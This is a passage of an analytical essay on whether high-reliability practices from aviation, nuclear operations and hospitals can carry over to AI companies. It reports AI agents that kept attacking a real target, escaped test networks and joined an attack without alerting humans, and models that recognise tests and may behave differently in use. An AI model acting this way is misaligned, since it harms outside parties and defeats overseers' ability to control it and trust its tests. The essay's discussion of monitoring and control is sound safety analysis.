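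That last weakness is serious. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A 2023 agreement to go no further than slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity was a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. A workable rule would probably have to combine perplexity with direct tests of what finished models can do.

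Altman supported the proposal, and OpenAI published its scores even though the scores could help competitors. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic, now answerable to shareholders, or companies that let anyone download their models would accept them. According to Lotz, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November by proposing limits on how intelligent AI should become.

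Agreement between companies would not be enough if governments opposed it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than a shared limit.

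Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving regulators the power to block training runs. He wrote that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about making the officials who would hold that power trustworthy. He also thinks that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would not address his concern about officials. Lawmakers could partly address that concern by requiring a regulator to publish its reasons for blocking a training run and allowing the company to appeal.

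## Whether the practices work and whether they transfer to AI

A regulator with the power to block a training run would also have to decide what a company must do before the run may continue. It could require the practices of aircraft carrier crews, reactor operators and air traffic controllers. Researchers still disagree about whether those practices are what keeps carriers and reactors safe, and a practice that works on a flight deck could fail in an AI company.

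### How researchers chose the first cases

The Berkeley researchers picked organisations that already had good records. A recollection quoted in *Organizing for Reliability* describes these organisations as doing risky work under time pressure, yet "in the best cases" being "nearly error free". This was a sensible way to learn how such organisations operate, but it could not show why they rarely fail.

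Suppose 100 organisations each run a 2% risk of catastrophe every year, whatever their habits. After 20 years, about 67 (100 × 0.98²⁰) will have clean records through luck alone. A researcher who visits three of the 67 will find common habits, such as long training and constant communication. She can't tell whether these habits helped unless she also studies the 33 that failed, which may have trained and communicated just as much.

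Some of the organisations originally studied also had serious accidents. In May 1981, a few years before the research began, an aircraft crashed on the deck of the carrier USS Nimitz and 14 people died. Pacific Gas and Electric was another of the original organisations. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people, and in 2018 a worn hook on one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85. Both disasters happened decades later and in other parts of the company, so they don't refute what the researchers saw in the 1980s, but they suggest that one control room can be highly reliable without the rest of the company becoming so.

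Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe (2007) partly fixed the selection problem by comparing strong and weak teams. They turned high-reliability habits into a questionnaire and gave it to 1,685 nurses on 125 hospital units. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. Those units may have had better staff or easier patients, so the study doesn't prove that the habits caused the difference. Uneven reporting would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one, because more open units should report more of their mistakes, as they did in Edmondson's study.

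### Close calls in American nuclear command

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, put the HRO account to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He asked whether it or Perrow's theory of normal accidents better fitted the history of America's nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline, constant training and several layers of backup, and they had never accidentally set off a nuclear weapon or started a war. If good organisation prevents accidents, their history should have included few close calls.

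Sagan found many near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error gave pilots the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Their superiors had told them to expect no drills, so they had good reason to think war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them before they took off.

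Sagan also found that backups could create new dangers. In 1968 the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base had survived if its communications failed. A fire broke out after someone put cushions beside a heating vent, and the plane crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if one had destroyed the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, the mistake the plane was there to prevent.

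Todd La Porte, one of the founders of the Berkeley project, replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that he and his colleagues had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. They had described how a few organisations did far better than expected, but had not promised that copying them would make other organisations safe. He and Rochlin also thought that the two theories addressed different questions and could both be useful.

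Sagan's evidence is strong against anyone who promises safety, but weaker against the claim that good organisation makes accidents rarer, since he had no similar but badly run nuclear force for comparison. The close calls fit either theory. An HRO researcher can see the Volk Field incident as people recovering from a surprise, while Perrow's supporters can see it as luck. A longer record doesn't easily settle the dispute either, because HRO researchers can say after an accident that the organisation was never highly reliable, and Perrow's supporters can say after a quiet decade that the accident is still to come.

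### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised both theories. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that researchers confused reliability with safety. In engineering, a part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the jolt of its legs unfolding made sensors signal a touchdown. The software, designed to shut off the engines at touchdown, did so while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

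AI agents can also be reliable but unsafe. An agent that retrieves the hidden information in every capture-the-flag exercise is very reliable, but one of Anthropic's models was pursuing that goal when it kept attacking a target it had recognised as real.

HRO researchers can fairly answer that Rochlin's criteria already require an HRO to operate safely as well as deliver its full service, so the complaint is partly about what "reliability" means. It still matters to AI companies, because they can count completed tasks far more easily than they can measure safety, and may be tempted to report task completion as if it were safety.

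Leveson and her colleagues also thought that the famous HROs were simpler than their admirers claimed. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep airliners miles apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. In Perrow's terms, the designers of air traffic control had removed much of the tight coupling. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's captain can send aircraft to land ashore when the deck is unsafe, but may not have that choice in combat. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) concluded that the HRO findings were of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

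HRO researchers can reply that aircraft stay apart only because controllers constantly keep them apart. Both sides may be right about air traffic control, but their views imply different priorities. An AI company persuaded by Leveson would first try to remove the danger through design, for example by testing agents on machines with no physical connection to the internet. It would rely on watchful staff only to manage whatever danger remained.

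### Hospitals that tried to become highly reliable

Hospitals have done the most to adopt HRO practice deliberately. One striking result comes from Genesis Health System in Iowa, whose programme Douglas Cropper and colleagues described in 2018. Leaders toured the wards asking about hazards, and staff held short safety meetings. Trained staff coached their colleagues, and managers praised people who caught an error in time. Serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. The hospitals defined these as departures from the standard of care that reached a patient and caused more than minor or minimal temporary harm.

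Raemon, who recounts the result in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, found a count of zero hard to believe. "Standard of care" is a vague term, and the hospitals' own risk specialists decided which reports might involve harm and needed investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly told nurses, who entered the reports for them. Under these rules, the count could fall because people expected the programme to succeed, without anyone lying. But Cropper and colleagues also found that reports of staff preventing harm rose over the same years, which would be surprising if people had stopped reporting.

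Two American children's hospitals published similar results. At Cincinnati Children's, serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 days of patient care, after adjusting for outpatient work. At Nationwide Children's in Ohio, they fell from 1.15 to 0.19.

None of these three studies had a control group. A hospital may start a safety programme after an unusually bad period, and its numbers would then probably improve anyway. Other things were changing too. From October 2008, for example, Medicare stopped paying American hospitals extra to treat certain injuries and infections that patients acquired during their stay.

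Amirta Benning and colleagues (2011) compared nine English hospitals in a broad safety programme with nine outside it. The programme was not based on the five HRO principles, but it used similar methods, including safety visits by leaders and training for staff. Several aspects of care improved in both groups, as did rates of infection with two common hospital bacteria. The programme made little detectable difference. If the researchers had looked only at the nine participating hospitals, they could have reported a success.

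In a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Stephanie Veazie and colleagues found that broad HRO programmes were associated with better staff ratings of safety and fewer serious safety events. They rated the evidence as weak, mainly because the studies had no concurrent control groups. The randomised checklist trial in Norway was stronger, but it tested only one practice, so it provides little evidence on whether the whole package works.

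Healthcare as a whole has not become highly reliable. Leveson writes in *Safety III* that progress since an influential 1999 report on medical error has been fairly limited outside a few targeted areas. David Bates and colleagues (2023) examined 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nearly a quarter of the patients suffered some harm from their care, and reviewers thought about a quarter of the harmful events were preventable. A hospital can therefore nearly eliminate one narrow category of harm while patients are still harmed in other ways.

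These results are consistent with a real and perhaps large benefit, but nobody has measured it well. They also support Raemon's worry that such programmes are too slow for AI. A company that started a nine-year programme in 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, would have designed it for text generators and would still be running it now that AI agents can break into computers.

### Robinson's case for borrowing

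The best-known recent argument for bringing these practices into AI is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. Robinson had resigned from OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the safety policy OpenAI cited when it paused work in August, according to The Indian Express.

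Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this worked well for chatbots. But agents act in the world, so they can do damage before anyone can fix the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his conclusion that AI now requires "something much closer to perfection the first time".

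He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports. On the radio he gave the example of a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a flight. The passengers are still safe because the airline organises its work so that one person's mistake is not enough to cause a crash. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's test networks, where a single misunderstanding with a supplier was enough to let agents reach the internet.

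Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes Robinson asking for two changes. AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers should develop new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. The need for new science shows the limits of expertise from other fields. A nuclear engineer can teach an AI company to verify a barrier twice, but she has no experience with systems that might behave differently when they think they are unobserved.

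OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. According to Mint, it also cited its work with outside evaluators and closer real-time monitoring. OpenAI's best evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved after poor test results, before any customer could use it. But its training pauses in July, August and September all followed incidents, and Robinson was criticising the habit of waiting for an incident.

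His comparison also leaves out how aviation became safe. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* says that experts in these industries learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. Engineers then worked out how to test for this properly. AI companies can adopt habits that aviation learned from its accidents, but some dangers of AI have no counterpart in aviation, so nobody has yet learned how to prevent them. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a meltdown, so the industry can't rely on learning from disasters as the others did.

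### Byrnes on what engineers need to know first

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued for borrowing safety practices from other fields. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that people worried about extinction from AI were making an extraordinarily dumb mistake by rejecting established safety practice. In 2022 he urged them to "actually write a damn specification". He pictured a document of hundreds of pages setting out how AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error was tolerable.

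In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the people Achiam criticised. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, spent several years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects and does not claim to be an expert. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company without human help.

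He first describes how his colleagues made things that had to work. They knew exactly what a device had to do and which temperatures, vibrations and attacks it had to withstand. A sensor, for example, might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a stated amount of noise. They understood the device well enough to calculate how it would perform from the properties of its parts, including how often parts would fail. They then took many measurements during tests and compared them with the calculations, because a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked. Inspections, careful record-keeping and a conscientious staff supported this work.

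The first step, specifying what the system should do, cannot be completed for AGI. Byrnes imagines an owner who wants an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could likewise work out what nobody had been able to write down.

The next steps then fail too. An AGI's environment would keep changing, partly because of what it and other AGIs did, so engineers could not list the conditions it had to withstand. They also could not calculate how it should behave in each situation, so they would have no firm standard to compare test results with. The AGI would also make decisions too quickly, and in too many places, for people to check each one.

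Byrnes still thinks that building AGI requires rigour. His colleagues could test their sensor on Earth by heating and shaking it, but it had to work on its first trip into the sun's atmosphere. AGIs would likewise have to behave well the first time they had a real chance to take power permanently. He thinks the method for building them must be at least as demanding as his colleagues' and would probably specify an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but he says he does not know what it would look like. He also thinks that AI companies lack the culture and the time for such work, a view close to Robinson's.

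One objection is that engineers need only specify what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system that followed a list of prohibitions to the letter would find loopholes, while one that followed its spirit would need only "don't do bad things". Nobody knows how to build a system that dependably obeys in either way.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so people can keep testing and correcting it. Byrnes compares this to testing smaller nuclear bombs to find out whether a large one might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show what the full-sized bomb would do.

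Readers of Byrnes's article raised better objections. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and requests for help with weapons. Another suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes replied that a car working 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track shows little about how it will handle at speed in cold rain. He argued that language models have the same weakness, since people keep finding unusual prompts that make even well-behaved models break their rules.

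A third reader recommended Leveson's methods, which start from the losses people want to avoid and then look for the conditions that could lead to them. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, its designers treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as a condition to prevent. They don't have to specify everything the device should do. This approach would not solve the problem of an AGI's motives, but it suits today's test environments well, because a team can specify that nothing may leave the network even though it can't specify everything an agent should do.

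Byrnes's argument is weaker against HRO practice than it first seems, because he is discussing how engineers guarantee a product's behaviour, while the HRO researchers studied how people run dangerous operations. Many of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 concerned networks, alerts and messages between teams, which people can specify and check. His argument is much stronger against the claim that getting these right would also make a far more capable system safe.

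### Carriers, reactors and AI companies compared

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI is not so new that safety work has to start from nothing. Older machines surprised their engineers too. On a space shuttle mission in 2008, a crack in a circuit made one component behave like a different one, and the control computers interpreted the same sensors differently. But the article deliberately leaves out dangers from hypothetical future AI, which are the ones Byrnes cares about. Whether a practice transfers to AI depends on whether AI development shares the features of the older work that the practice needs.

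| Feature of the older work | Carrier or reactor | AI development | Practices that need it | Practices that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Similar equipment for decades | New models every few months | Detailed operating procedures; relying on the most experienced person | Stop-work authority; read-back; asking for dissent |
| Quick feedback | Seconds after a landing | Hours for a crashed run, but months or never for hidden misbehaviour | Expert intuition; learning from debriefs | Written predictions; stopping conditions set in advance |
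| Repetition | Thousands of landings but few real emergencies | Thousands of tests but few very large training runs | Drills; statistics on near misses | Pre-mortems; outside review |
| Weak competition | No commercial rivals for the Navy, few for most utilities in 1979 | Rivals a few months behind | Peer inspection; long pauses | Isolation checks; short stops |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Largely true | Sometimes false | Approval based on test results | Physical barriers; limited access; monitoring in use |

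A checklist describing how one AI model tends to misbehave may be out of date by the next release. Networks, access rules and shutdown commands change more slowly, so a team could reuse a checklist for sealing a network many times, though it would still need to add checks as agents became better at finding holes.

Raemon considered the lack of feedback the main reason to doubt that HRO practice would suit AI research. People on aircraft carriers and in hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks, and a mistake often causes an accident soon afterwards. An AI company can create some of the missing feedback itself. Airport X-ray machines, for example, sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag, and the screener then learns whether she caught it. Evaluators could similarly plant signs of misbehaviour in transcripts and show readers what they had missed, but the readers would learn to recognise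 only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone had thought to plant.

AI developers can save a model and put it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which no navy can do with a crew. After a break-in, investigators could restart agents from just before it happened and test whether a different instruction would have prevented it. Companies can't afford to repeat their largest training runs this way, so mistakes in those runs are harder to study.

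Competition makes cooperation harder but doesn't rule it out. Airlines compete fiercely, yet they share safety reports, partly because a crash frightens passengers away from flying. An airline reveals little to competitors when it reports that a pilot misread a chart, but an AI company's account of how its agents escaped might reveal how it trains them or give attackers a method to copy. Companies could begin with reports that reveal neither, such as a warning that a supplier's supposedly sealed network was connected to the internet.

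The last feature differs most from earlier experience. Robinson warned that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had already asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

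Regulators have dealt with products that behave well only during tests, though the best-known case was deliberate. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less while it ran. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI companies can similarly monitor models in real use and compare their behaviour with the test results, but only after release, when a dangerous model might already have caused harm.

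Barriers don't depend on honest test results, but agents put more strain on them than seawater puts on a submarine, because an agent can search for the weakest point. On this problem, an AI company may learn more from people who guard nuclear weapons than from those who run reactors. The US military does not let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon, because it assumes that a trusted person might prove untrustworthy. A company could likewise require a second approval, from someone or something the agent cannot influence, before an agent takes a dangerous step.

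Using another AI model for that approval may add less safety than it seems to, because the two models may make the same mistakes. One of Byrnes's readers hoped that a data centre full of AIs could provide redundancy, as a good institution does with unreliable people. If three checkers each miss one dangerous action in 100, all three will miss only one in a million if their mistakes are independent, but could miss nearly one in 100 if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and none alerted a human, so an AI company should not assume that its agents will make independent mistakes.

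### When borrowed practices become rituals

David Manheim, who researches risk and AI policy, argued in 2023 that safety cultures usually grow around routines. Crews repeat checklists and drills for dangers they face now, which keeps those dangers in mind. He thought most AI risks were rare, lay in the future or fell on people outside the company, so AI staff had little to rehearse and few personal reasons to be careful, unlike pilots, who are aboard the planes they fly.

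Manheim also wrote that AI companies were not putting safety ahead of profit, whereas airlines and nuclear operators know that a serious accident can stop their business. He added that many AI staff came from universities, where few people consider the risks of their own research, or from start-ups that prize speed. He suggested that hazard analysis, audits and attempts to break systems might partly make up for the missing routines.

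The first of these arguments is now partly out of date, because agents that leave their test networks are a present danger and a team can rehearse cutting them off every week. The argument about incentives has held up better. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson believed he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

A LessWrong commenter gave a sharper warning about AI companies that copy practices from aviation and medicine. If a practice is expensive, doesn't suit the work or deals with failures that nobody can simulate, people will follow it only superficially. They will also get used to ignoring a safety rule, and may then start ignoring rules that matter. This may have partly happened with surgical checklists in Ontario's hospitals. An AI company could guard against it by planting harmless faults from time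 to time, then fixing or dropping any check that repeatedly misses them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar mistake across a whole organisation. It draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Announcing a "no-blame culture" and holding a training day does not by itself change what happens to people who delay a launch. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash.

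One of the article's examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that correctly showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had specialists, a procedure and an accurate warning, but it had not committed to acting on a warning when doing so would slow its growth.

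*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends assurance cases to make such commitments harder to avoid. In an assurance case, a company writes down a limited claim about safety, such as "agents in this test cannot reach the internet", and the evidence for it. It also names the people responsible for challenging the claim and for deciding whether the challenge succeeds. The critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision, or the document becomes another formality. An AI company would also have to agree before the test what it will do if the claim fails, as with stopping conditions.
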